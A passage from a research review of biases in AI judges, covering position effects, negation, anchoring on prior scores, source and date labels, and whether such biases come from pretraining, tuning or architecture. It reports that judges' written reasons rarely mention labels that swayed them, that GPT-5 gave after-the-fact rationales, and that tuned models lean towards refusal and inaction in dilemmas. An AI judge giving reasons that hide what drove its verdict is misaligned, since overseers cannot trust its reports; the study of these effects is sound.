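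The cancellation also works for longer lists. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, use all rotations of the list. For three options these are ABC, BCA and CAB, so every option occupies every slot once. Suppose option i has an underlying score c_i and slot j adds a bonus b_j. In rotation t, the log-probability of option i is

log p_t(i) = c_i + b_j − log Z_t

where j is the slot that option i occupies in that rotation, and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging over all K rotations gives

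average of log p_t(i) = c_i + average of b_j − average of log Z_t

Every option appears in every slot, so the average bonus is the same for all of them. The last term is also the same for every option, so the difference between options i and k is c_i − c_k, which does not depend on position.

The proof requires a constant bonus, but in real models the bonus is only roughly constant. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models on two tasks that involve sorting a text into one of 20 categories. The table shows how often reversing the list of categories changed the model's choice.

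| Task | Single reading | Average over 20 rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' banking questions | 32.8% | 13.8% |
| Newsgroup posts | 33.4% | 18.3% |

Averaging also made the choices 7.2 and 5.9 percentage points more accurate. But if position only added a constant, reversing the list would have changed nothing after averaging.

The likely reason is that rotation moves options to new slots without changing their neighbours much. B directly follows A in two of the three rotations of ABC, but A directly follows B in two of the three rotations of the reversed list, CBA. A model whose judgment of A depends on what it read before can therefore give different averages for the two lists. The earlier experiments with a replaced answer suggest that this happens, since the replacement had more influence when the judge read it first.

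With two options, averaging reduced the changes from 18.0% to zero. Two options have only two orders, and reversing the list produces the same two prompts, so this result was guaranteed and does not show that the bonus for coming first was constant. If the judge gives A a larger bonus than it gives B, part of the difference stays in the average, and more swapping cannot reveal it.

Using every possible order would make the result independent of the starting order for longer lists too, but the number of orders grows quickly. Three answers have six possible orders, five have 120, and 20 have more than two quintillion. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them, so that the same options give the same result whatever their starting order. The choice could still depend on which options are next to each other alphabetically.

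Rotating the options still takes one model call per option, so the researchers also tried stopping once the leading option was far enough ahead. For one of two models, this cut the number of calls roughly in half and changed at most about 1% of the final choices. For the other, they could not verify that the changes stayed below 1%.

The options in these experiments were category names, so the remaining error may differ for full answers. The method also needs the model's probabilities. When a judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a near-certain verdict, averaging its probabilities adds little information unless developers run it many times in each order.

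### Estimating the lean and subtracting it

Existing data sometimes contains each pair of answers in only one order. If answer A always came first and usually won, you can't tell from that data whether A was better or the judge favoured the first slot.

Cai and colleagues show that other pairs can settle the question. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the answer named first in each comparison also appears first. With scores s and a constant bonus b, the log-odds of the three first-place answers add up to

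(s_A − s_B + b) + (s_B − s_C + b) + (s_C − s_A + b) = 3b

The scores cancel and only the bonus remains, even though no pair appeared in both orders. But circular preferences could produce the same sum without any position effect. The estimate is more reliable when it combines many such loops in different directions, or when some pairs appear in both orders.

To test the approach, Cai and colleagues took the five least consistent judges and kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons. Scores that ignored the order then predicted human preferences much worse, while scores from a model that accounted for each judge's own bias toward the first or second answer stayed about as accurate as before. This also held when they added eight simulated judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time.

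Combining several judges without such a correction is riskier. Zhang, Meng and colleagues suggest that opposing biases cancel when judges work together, but all three of their judges favoured the second answer. A panel of these judges would also favour the second answer if it saw each pair in only one order.

### Training judges to be consistent

Developers can also try to change the judge itself, most simply by putting examples of good judgments in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three examples (a win for the first answer, a win for the second and a tie), and its consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%. The longer prompts made each call four times as expensive.

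A further step is to retrain the judge. Cai and colleagues cite two 2026 projects that do this, including FairJudge. A simple version would show the judge each training pair in both orders and penalise it whenever the verdicts differ. Another would average the judge's log-odds over both orders and train it to reproduce that average from a single order, so it would later need only one call per comparison.

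Either method needs a separate check of accuracy because a more consistent judge is not necessarily a more accurate one, as Zheng and colleagues noted about their examples. A judge penalized for changing its verdict when the answers are swapped could avoid the penalty by calling every pair a tie, or by always choosing the longer answer.

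## Experiments that change the wording around the answers

An AI judge can change its verdict when the words around the answers change, even if the answers and their order stay the same. Researchers call many of these wording changes "framing", but the term covers four different manipulations.

| What changes | Example | Same information? | Closest finding in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording | "8 of 10 claims are correct" or "2 of 10 are wrong" | Yes | The disease problem |
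| A question or its negation | "Is this toxic?" or "Is this non-toxic?" | Yes | A tendency to agree with survey statements |
| A label for source or date | "Written by a human author" | No | Lower opinions of work labelled as AI-made |
| A previous score | "Prior score: 2.5" | No | Anchoring on an arbitrary number |

Only the first two are framing in the strict sense. Telling a judge the consequences of its verdict adds information, as a label or a previous score does.

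Gain–loss wording has the closest human counterpart but the least evidence from AI judges. No published experiment appears to have asked a judge to compare answers described by their successes in one condition and by their failures in the other. The nearest test is *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026), which asked eight small open-weight models about short scenarios involving people from different social groups. The scenarios left out the key fact, so the right answer was always "unknown". On average, the models' answers were about twice as biased towards stereotypes when the question had a harmful tone as when it had a neutral or positive one. The gap shrank by 92% on average when the models considered the opposite wording and then revised their answers.

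### Toxic or non-toxic

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges the same questions in opposite forms. The researchers asked whether an answer was truthful or, in the opposite form, "not truthful", whether a text was toxic or "non-toxic", and whether a sentence was grammatically correct or "incorrect". For responses to harmful requests, they asked whether each response gave concrete guidance towards the prohibited goal or, in the opposite form, avoided doing so. They used 300 of these responses and 1,000 items for each of the other tasks. The judges reasoned step by step, wrote a one-sentence reason and then answered yes or no.

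A consistent judge answers yes to exactly one question in each pair. Hwang and colleagues counted a contradiction whenever a judge answered yes to both or no to both. The table shows the average contradiction rate over the four tasks for eight of the judges. It also shows how far each judge's share of yes answers was from the 50% that a consistent judge would give.

| Judge | Contradictions | Lean towards yes, in percentage points |
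|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |

Noise explains little of this for GPT-5-mini. When it answered identical prompts three times, its verdicts disagreed on only 0.8% of items. All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the Qwen models were mixed.

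These small leans account for most of the contradictions in some judges. If y is the share of pairs with two yeses and n the share with two noes, the contradiction rate is y + n and the lean is (y − n) / 2. Across all items, GPT-5 contradicted itself on about 4.7% of pairs and had a lean of −1.4 points, so roughly 1.0% of its pairs had two yeses and 3.7% had two noes. Llama 3.3 70B leaned the other way, with two yeses on 6.6% of pairs and two noes on 1.8%.

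Hwang and colleagues point out that they tested negation, not the gain–loss effect known from human decisions under risk. A judge might therefore give contradictory answers simply because it misread the question.

### Misreading "not"

A judge that overlooked the "non-" in "non-toxic" would answer yes to both questions for toxic texts and no to both for harmless ones. If half the texts were toxic, it would contradict itself on every text but answer yes and no equally often. Llama 3.2 1B came close to this pattern, while Qwen 2.5 3B did not because it usually answered no to both questions.

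For GPT-5, double yeses and an equal number of double noes make up about 2% of pairs, which misreading and noise could explain. The other 2.7% are extra double noes, which neither misreading nor noise would produce on a balanced set of items. This split is approximate because some sets may not be balanced.

The type of negation seems to matter too. Averaged over the 14 judges, the contradiction rate was about 25% for "not truthful" and for "avoid", 18% for "non-toxic" and 17% for "incorrect". The tasks differ in difficulty, so the wording may not be the cause. But Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 71% of the toxicity items and only 4% of the grammar items, which suggests that a model can handle one form of negation and fail on another.

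GPT-5's written reasons suggest a different problem, in which it understood the negation but assessed the same response differently depending on the question. In one case, it judged a response describing a video game that glorifies war against civilians. Asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 said yes, because it outlined specific design elements. Asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, GPT-5 again said yes, because the description was generic and had no implementation details. Each reason fits its question. Hwang and colleagues see these reasons as rationalisation after the fact. The response may also have been a borderline case, in which each question drew GPT-5's attention to different parts of the text.

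### Agreeing and disagreeing

People in surveys tend to agree with statements whatever their content, an effect that one estimate puts at around 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the same bias by varying the wording of questions about legal texts. The wordings included "Do you agree that this sentence is a definition?" and "Do you disagree that this sentence is a definition?" Braun concluded that, in English, the models tend to answer "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

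The published counts do not support this conclusion. For the "disagree" question, Braun compared the number of noes with the number of times the model chose "not a definition" under neutral wording. But a no to this question means that the sentence *is* a definition. Combining the two questions is safer, since a consistent model answers yes to one and no to the other, and so answers yes 50% of the time overall. In English, GPT-4o answered yes 49% of the time and the other four models 60 to 65%. Most of these models leaned towards yes, as people do. The two Llama models and GPT-4o leaned in the same directions as in Hwang and colleagues' experiment.

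People and models diverge more clearly in moral dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call while your roommate has a serious problem. The question can be whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on it rather than help, and answering no to both is a contradiction.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on dilemmas of this kind. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In one experiment, 474 people and the models answered logically equivalent versions of the same dilemmas. The models leaned towards answering no, while people's answers stayed relatively stable. The same difference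 appeared with everyday conflicts taken from Reddit. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported this lean for every model except GPT-4o.

The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. In the roommate example, that preference alone would produce a no to the first question and a yes to the second, so it can't explain two noes. Cheung and colleagues found both biases in Meta's chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version that had only been pretrained.

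### Separating the word from the verdict

"Yes" and "no" differ in meaning, in wording, and often in their position in the prompt, such as when it offers "Yes or No". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million calls to ten newer models. Huang had the models approve or oppose a course of action, with "yes" printed first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the rest.

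Let d be the probability that a model endorses the action when endorsing it takes a yes, minus the probability when it takes a no. Without any bias, d is zero. The pulls of the word and of its position are then

word = ½ × (d with yes first + d with no first)

position = ½ × (d with yes first − d with no first)

With reasoning off and "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a d of −0.91, close to the largest possible bias. Its tendency to choose the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and its tendency to choose the option printed last accounted for −0.21, so d was about −0.49 with "no" printed first. The bias did not come from a tendency to reject the action.

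GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, would pass this test, with a d of only −0.08. But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, the model preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42. It tended to approve when asked about approval and to oppose when asked about opposition. This looks more like people's tendency to agree than anything in the older models does. A yes/no test can miss this tendency because agreeing always requires the word "yes", so a bias against the word can cancel a preference for agreeing.

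Reasoning reduced these effects, but unevenly. It moved Sonnet 4.5's d towards zero by 0.70, while Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell only from 0.42 to 0.22. As with position effects, all these effects were largest when the model had no clear preference and disappeared when it clearly favoured one side.

Huang's remedy was to let the models state their decisions in their own words and have a second model classify them. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the statements and never assigned opposite decisions. An AI judge could likewise write down its finding and have another model turn it into a yes or no. That should keep a word or label from swaying the answer, but it would not have helped GPT-5 with the video game, where the finding itself changed.

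### Questions that name a wrong answer

Instructions to a judge often name the property it should look for, and naming a possibility can make a model more likely to accept it. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) measured this with nine open-weight models and cases from law, finance and medicine. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed. The right category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer".

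The models chose among four categories and were right 55 to 62% of the time when the wording was neutral, 70 to 90% when the question pointed to the right category, and 48 to 62% when it pointed to a wrong one. These figures include versions that added a supporting reason. When the question named a category without giving a reason, Mistral 7B's accuracy was 88% with the right name and 28% with a wrong one. Larger models were less affected, and Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell only from 67% to 61%. A misleading reason did less harm when the question was neutral, with accuracy between 67% and 85%.

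Kim and colleagues also asked yes/no questions in plain and negated forms, and no model answered every version correctly for even one case. That standard is hard to meet because each case had more than 54 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of 54 versions right in only about 6% of cases.

But these models were right on only 52 to 61% of the yes/no questions, so they may not have understood many of the cases. They also had to answer without reasoning first. Some of the negated questions took the form "This is not a courts question, correct?", and a bare "no" to that is ambiguous even between people. The result is therefore weak evidence about how negation affects strong judges that reason before they answer.

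### A previous score

AI judges often assess work that they or another judge has already scored. If a draft fails, a model revises it and the judge scores the new version, sometimes with the old score still in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the old score influences the new one.

Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. In the first condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, it also learned that the text was a revision. In the third, it saw the attempt number and a prior score as well. This score was a random number below 4, but the judge could not know this. The table compares the third condition with the first.

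| Judge | Change in score | Change in acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was distinguishable from zero for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. The two largest drops came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, so using a stronger judge did not reduce the effect. The effect was weak for code reviews and similar in size across the other three kinds of text.

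In the human counterpart, a 1974 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Anchoring in this sense means that seeing a higher number leads to a higher estimate.

GPT-4.1 behaved differently on one creative writing task. Its average score was 5.00 without any history, 4.80 when the prompt said the text was a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave a prior score. It hardly mattered whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, so GPT-4.1 may have been marking the text down because an earlier version had failed. On one summary, by contrast, its score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the prior score, as in human anchoring. The experiment included no prior scores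 of 4 or more, so it can't show whether a high prior score would raise a judge's score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summary. Without either remedy, the prior score lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43. The reduction grew to 0.63 when GPT-4.1 had to analyse each criterion separately first, and was 0.46 when the prompt told it to disregard prior scores and revision history. With that instruction, the size of the prior score no longer affected the rating, but the presence of a prior score still lowered it.

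The warning worked better on a second task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted messages from marketing campaigns into three categories and the researchers compared its answers with human labels. When they showed it a wrong label as the earlier verdict for 219 messages, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label.

The experiment also included another 222 messages, which an older classifier had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. Because neither group of messages ever came with a correct earlier label, the experiment measures the harm from trusting an earlier judge when it is wrong, but not the benefit when it is right. Removing the earlier judgement from the prompt is still the surest way to get an independent second opinion.

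### Labels for source and date

*The Judge Who Never Admits* used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. Six judges saw each pair with both texts labelled, then saw it again with the labels swapped. The table shows, for four of the judges, how many percentage points the swap added to the share of choices going to the text with the favoured label.

| Judge | 2025 or 1950, answers | 2025 or 1950, stories | Human or AI, answers | Human or AI, stories |
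|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 14 | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 29 | 7 | 25 |

All four judges favoured text labelled "2025" or "human". The date label had its largest effect on Claude 3 Haiku, at 71 points for stories. Labels calling the authors educated or uneducated also had large effects, up to 74 points for Qwen3 on stories. Gender and ethnicity labels made little difference.

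The judges' explanations mentioned the source in at most 2% of cases. When comparing factual answers, four of the six judges never mentioned the date, while Gemma 3 27B mentioned it in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%. For stories, no judge mentioned the date in more than 5% of its explanations. As *The Judge Who Never Admits* notes, anyone who checked these judges by reading their reasons would miss most of the effect. However, the judges gave their verdict before their reason, so the explanations may not have influenced the decision. A judge that reasons first might mention the labels more often.

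People react to such labels too. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version for 30 of the styles, and 556 people and 13 models chose whether the book's version or GPT-4's matched the style better. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

| Labels | People | Models |
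|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the correct source labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points (0.56 in log-odds) and the models' choices by 34.3 points (1.44 in log-odds) in the same direction. Part of the gap may come from models making more uniform choices than a crowd of people, as with the shopping agents.

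The effect of a label is hard to correct with a fixed adjustment because, unlike a constant preference for the first answer, it can vary from text to text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave the same material about 4.9 on average when it was labelled as their own and 4.5 when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of who produced it. But *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that the direction of the effect can depend on the judge and the document. Claude rated a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini rated a text about the economist Cournot 0.28 lower under a rival's name. Hiding the labels avoids the need for a correction.

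### When a label is evidence

A judge that responds to a label is not always making a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that A is better than B should be

log-odds from the texts alone + log [ P(labels | A is better, texts) / P(labels | B is better, texts) ]

The second term is zero if the labels add no information about quality beyond what is in the texts. In that case, any shift in the verdict is an error.

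An answer's date can be legitimate evidence of its quality. Suppose a judge compares two answers about the recommended dose of a medicine, one from 1950 and one from 2025, and can't look up current guidelines. Medical advice has changed a great deal since 1950, and the texts may not show which answer is out of date, so a judge that ignored the dates would do worse.

Whether a person or a model wrote a passage shouldn't affect a judgment of its style. If the question is which passage sounds more like Cockney, everything relevant is on the page. Haverals and Martin's original labels are a slightly imperfect test of this because they named Queneau, who had chosen the styles, and a reader might reasonably trust his version. But the models showed a similar bias when the labels said only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored".

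The experiments with date labels fall between these two examples. A date matters for some factual questions, but it should matter much less for the quality of a story. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B responded to dates more strongly for factual answers than for stories, as they should. Qwen3 responded to dates almost equally in both cases.

Because the researchers assigned the labels themselves, the labels carried no real information. The judges didn't know this, so a changed verdict shows that the label had an influence, but not that the influence was unreasonable. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests deciding whether to keep a bias by how well it works in practice. For labels, that would mean giving judges the true dates and sources and checking whether their verdicts become more accurate. The result would hold only as long as the labels are true,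 since anyone can write "by an expert in the field" above an answer.

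## Whether the effects come from human data

People and language models both judge a text more favorably when its label names a human author, and both tend to score a passage lower after reading several good ones. The models may have learned these habits from people, but the shared effects could also have other causes. These explanations predict different results.

One possible cause of the effects is the human text that models are trained on. In pretraining, the first stage of training, models learn to predict the next word of mostly human writing. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they may pick up people's reasoning shortcuts along with their language. If so, the effects should exist right after pretraining, and they should weaken if developers remove the relevant text from the training data.

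The effects could also come from tuning, when developers train the model on example answers and often on human ratings. Raters who are swayed by context could pass that tendency on to the model. Effects from this source should be weak before tuning and depend on the tuning data.

The network's architecture could also produce an effect. If so, the effect should appear even in networks trained without anything written or rated by a person.

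Finally, the effect may be a sensible response to the task, because a menu can reveal something about what a person wants. Suppose a shopper is equally likely to care most about quality or about price, and shows an assistant a shortlist of two high-quality products and a cheap one. Suppose also that 60% of quality-minded shoppers and 30% of price-minded shoppers would make such a list. The odds are then two to one that this shopper cares most about quality. An assistant that leans towards quality as a result violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives without making a mistake. People may reason the same way, so people and AI judges could both show the effect without one learning it from the other. In AI feedback, though, the answers are usually samples from a model, so the menu reveals little about the user's taste.

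### Before and after tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared models from three families before and after tuning. They used three tasks, and only the first changed the set of options, by adding a decoy to a choice between two products. The second tested the *certainty effect*, people's tendency to prefer a sure gain to a gamble that is worth more on average. The third tested *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

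Each score in the table is the share of target answers when the trigger is present minus the share when it is absent. A positive score matches the human bias.

| Model | Decoy for the dearer product | Decoy for the cheaper product | Certainty | Belief (invalid arguments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained only | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
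| GPT-3.5, also trained on human feedback | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained only | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained only | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The certainty and belief scores rose in every family, although T5's rise in certainty was not significant. The decoy results were mixed. GPT-4, tested with one example in the prompt, scored 0.38 when the decoy favoured the more expensive product and only 0.05 when it favoured the cheaper one.

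GPT-3 scored negative because it chose the last option almost every time, not because decoys put it off. Itzhak and colleagues used every order of the options, so a model that always picks the last one will choose the target in half of the two-product menus and a third of the three-product menus, which gives a score of −0.17. Such a model can't show a decoy effect, because it ignores the products. Tuning taught GPT-3 to compare them, which made a decoy effect possible, whatever its source. Flan-T5 already picked the more expensive product nearly every time without a decoy, so adding one could only lower that share, which explains its score of −0.18.

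The experiment therefore can't settle whether tuning created these biases or brought out something the models had already learned, and Itzhak and colleagues left that question open.

Later evidence is mixed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors made by earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. But the biases that Cheung and colleagues found in moral dilemmas appeared in Llama 3.1 only after tuning.

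Evidence from inside the models suggests that alignment tuning amplifies biases already present after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines patterns of internal activity linked to biases triggered by cues in the prompt, such as a user suggesting an answer. These patterns are faint after pretraining, and tuning makes them three to five times stronger.

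The same paper excludes the Qwen models from one comparison because their pretrained versions behaved unusually. Qwen's developers had used earlier tuned models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it, which may be the reason. Either way, a recent model can learn from other models' tuned behaviour before its own tuning begins, so comparing models before and after tuning no longer cleanly separates the effects of pretraining from those of tuning.

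### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, returned to the question with a better design. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases. If pretraining causes the biases, they should be more similar among models that share a pretrained base than among models tuned on the same data, and the reverse should hold if the tuning data causes them.

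Sharing a base model mattered more than sharing tuning data. When each model's 32 scores are treated as a point in space, models with the same base were on average 11% closer together than models with different bases. Models with the same tuning data were only 4% closer. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that tuning adjusts them. But 11% is a small difference, and much of the variation must come from elsewhere.

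Some of the variation in these effects is due to chance. With the same base, data and settings, OLMo's score for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 with three different random seeds. The 2023 comparisons had only one model at each stage, so some of their differences may also be due to chance.

Two of the 32 biases, framing and anchoring, are close to effects found in AI judges. The table shows scores averaged over three seeds.

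| Bias | Pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | OLMo | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Framing | T5 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | OLMo | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Anchoring | T5 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Both biases depend on the base model and hardly change with the tuning data. The framing result is less certain, though, because the large gap between the models disappears in their original, fully tuned versions, which scored 0.35 (OLMo) and 0.44 (T5). To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues had trained only a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. This lighter tuning may leave more of the pretrained model's behaviour intact. The anchoring gap remains in the original models, which scored 0.06 (OLMo) and 0.33 (T5).

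The overall pattern also held for six fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had released, so light tuning can't be the whole explanation.

The experiment is limited as evidence about AI judges mainly because none of its 32 biases is an attraction, compromise, similarity or position effect, and because its tuning data consisted of instructions with answers, not preference ratings. It therefore can't show what raters pass on. The differences it groups under "pretraining" also go beyond human text, since OLMo and T5 have different architectures. A direct test would pretrain the same network twice, once with and once without the text suspected of teaching an effect. That would be expensive, and no such test of context effects appears to exist.

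There is direct evidence that models copy people's reported behaviour, but only for reports given in the prompt. In *Mimicry without understanding*, ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed accounts of what people had done even when those accounts clearly gave no indication of people's preferences. If models treat their training text the same way, research papers about human biases could teach them those biases.

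### How order can matter without human examples

The case for a non-human cause is strongest for position effects. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's representation with information from other tokens. Most language models use *causal attention*, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

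Take a text of three tokens and suppose that each token draws equally on everything available to it. After one layer, the last token is an even mix of all three. In the second layer it again takes a third from each, but by now the second token is half made up of the first. The first token's share of the result is

1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 61%

Real transformers also have *residual connections*, which carry part of each token's representation forward unchanged. The table shows what the last token contains without these connections and with connections that carry half of each representation forward.

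| Layers | Without residual connections (first / second / third token) | With residual connections (first / second / third token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 17% / 17% / 67% |
| 2 | 61% / 28% / 11% | 32% / 24% / 44% |
| 3 | 79% / 18% / 4% | 45% / 25% / 30% |

Causal attention gives more influence to tokens at the beginning of the text, and residual connections preserve the influence of tokens at the end. In a three-layer example with both mechanisms, the middle token has the least influence, regardless of what the tokens mean.

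*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses this kind of equal mixing to model a network with random weights. The same U-shape appeared in an actual 24-layer Qwen2 network before training and remained after pretraining.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that under causal attention without residual connections, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. They also analysed position encoding, which gives the network each token's position. Common versions give nearby tokens more weight, which works against the pull towards the start.

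They then trained small networks on sequences of eight random points, each with a label. The network had to find the point that matched a query and return its label. The match was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions, so the data did not favour any position. The networks still did better when the match came early, and adding layers increased this bias. Training data can matter too. When the match was always first or last during training, networks with position encodings did worst when it was in the middle.

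Real models do not collapse onto the first token as that proof predicts, apparently because they have residual connections. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) added these connections to the theory and compared its predictions with the measured influence of each token in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Including the connections reduced the average discrepancy from 0.62 to 0.09.

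Models can closely resemble people without copying them. People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, and models that had to recall only the latest words did best near the end. Small GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the beginning and end better than the middle, as people do, although their training included no examples of human recall. T5, which doesn't use causal attention on the list, showed no preference for the beginning.

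These results concern how much influence a piece of text has, not how favourably a judge rates it. A judge that draws more heavily on the first answer might notice more of its strengths or more of its mistakes. The architecture can therefore explain why order matters, but not which answer benefits.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, changed the architecture of existing judges without retraining them. They let each answer draw on the other and assigned positions by the strength of attention between the texts instead of their order in the prompt, so the verdict can't depend on which answer came first. This raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 78.9% to 87.6% on pairs of answers to reasoning problems, and from 76.0% to 77.4% across all question types. The method takes about twice as long and requires access to the model's internals.

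Order can affect a transformer's output only through causal attention and position encoding. Changing them would also remove a first-answer preference learned from human raters, so removing the bias this way does not prove that the architecture causes it.

The direction of the bias seems to depend on something else. In the same tests, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter version leaned the other way and was right 87.2% of the time when the better answer came first and 75.7% when it came second. The bias can also change direction within a single model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second of two news summaries in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 tasks.

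### Luxuries and staples

An effect that came from human text might be expected to work as it does in people. Sun and colleagues tested this with 100 products, such as jam and chef's knives, each in five versions of rising price and quality. Each question offered two neighbouring versions, one standard and one premium, and the researchers asked it in both orders. They then repeated the questions with small changes to the premium version's price or quality, for about 140,000 trials in total.

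Each of the five pairs of cues had one version suggesting a luxury and one suggesting a practical purchase. Describing the purchase as a treat instead of an ordinary purchase had the largest effect, raising the share of premium choices by 248%. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised it by 36%.

Sun and colleagues could measure sensitivity to price and quality in ten of their 12 models, giving 50 combinations of model and cue. The theory predicts that a luxury cue makes a model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both changes went as predicted in 26% of combinations, close to the 25% expected by chance. Only one went as predicted in 62%, and both went the opposite way in 12%.

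However, the models were not choosing at random. On average, doubling the premium version's relative price lowered its share by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised the share by 44 points.

The results fit another part of the theory better, which is that people first sort a purchase into a category, such as luxury or staple, partly by recalling similar purchases. When Sun and colleagues placed eight example purchases before a neutral question, the premium share was 49% if all the examples had practical cues and 74% if all had luxury cues. Cues also had the largest effect on products that were neither obvious luxuries nor obvious staples.

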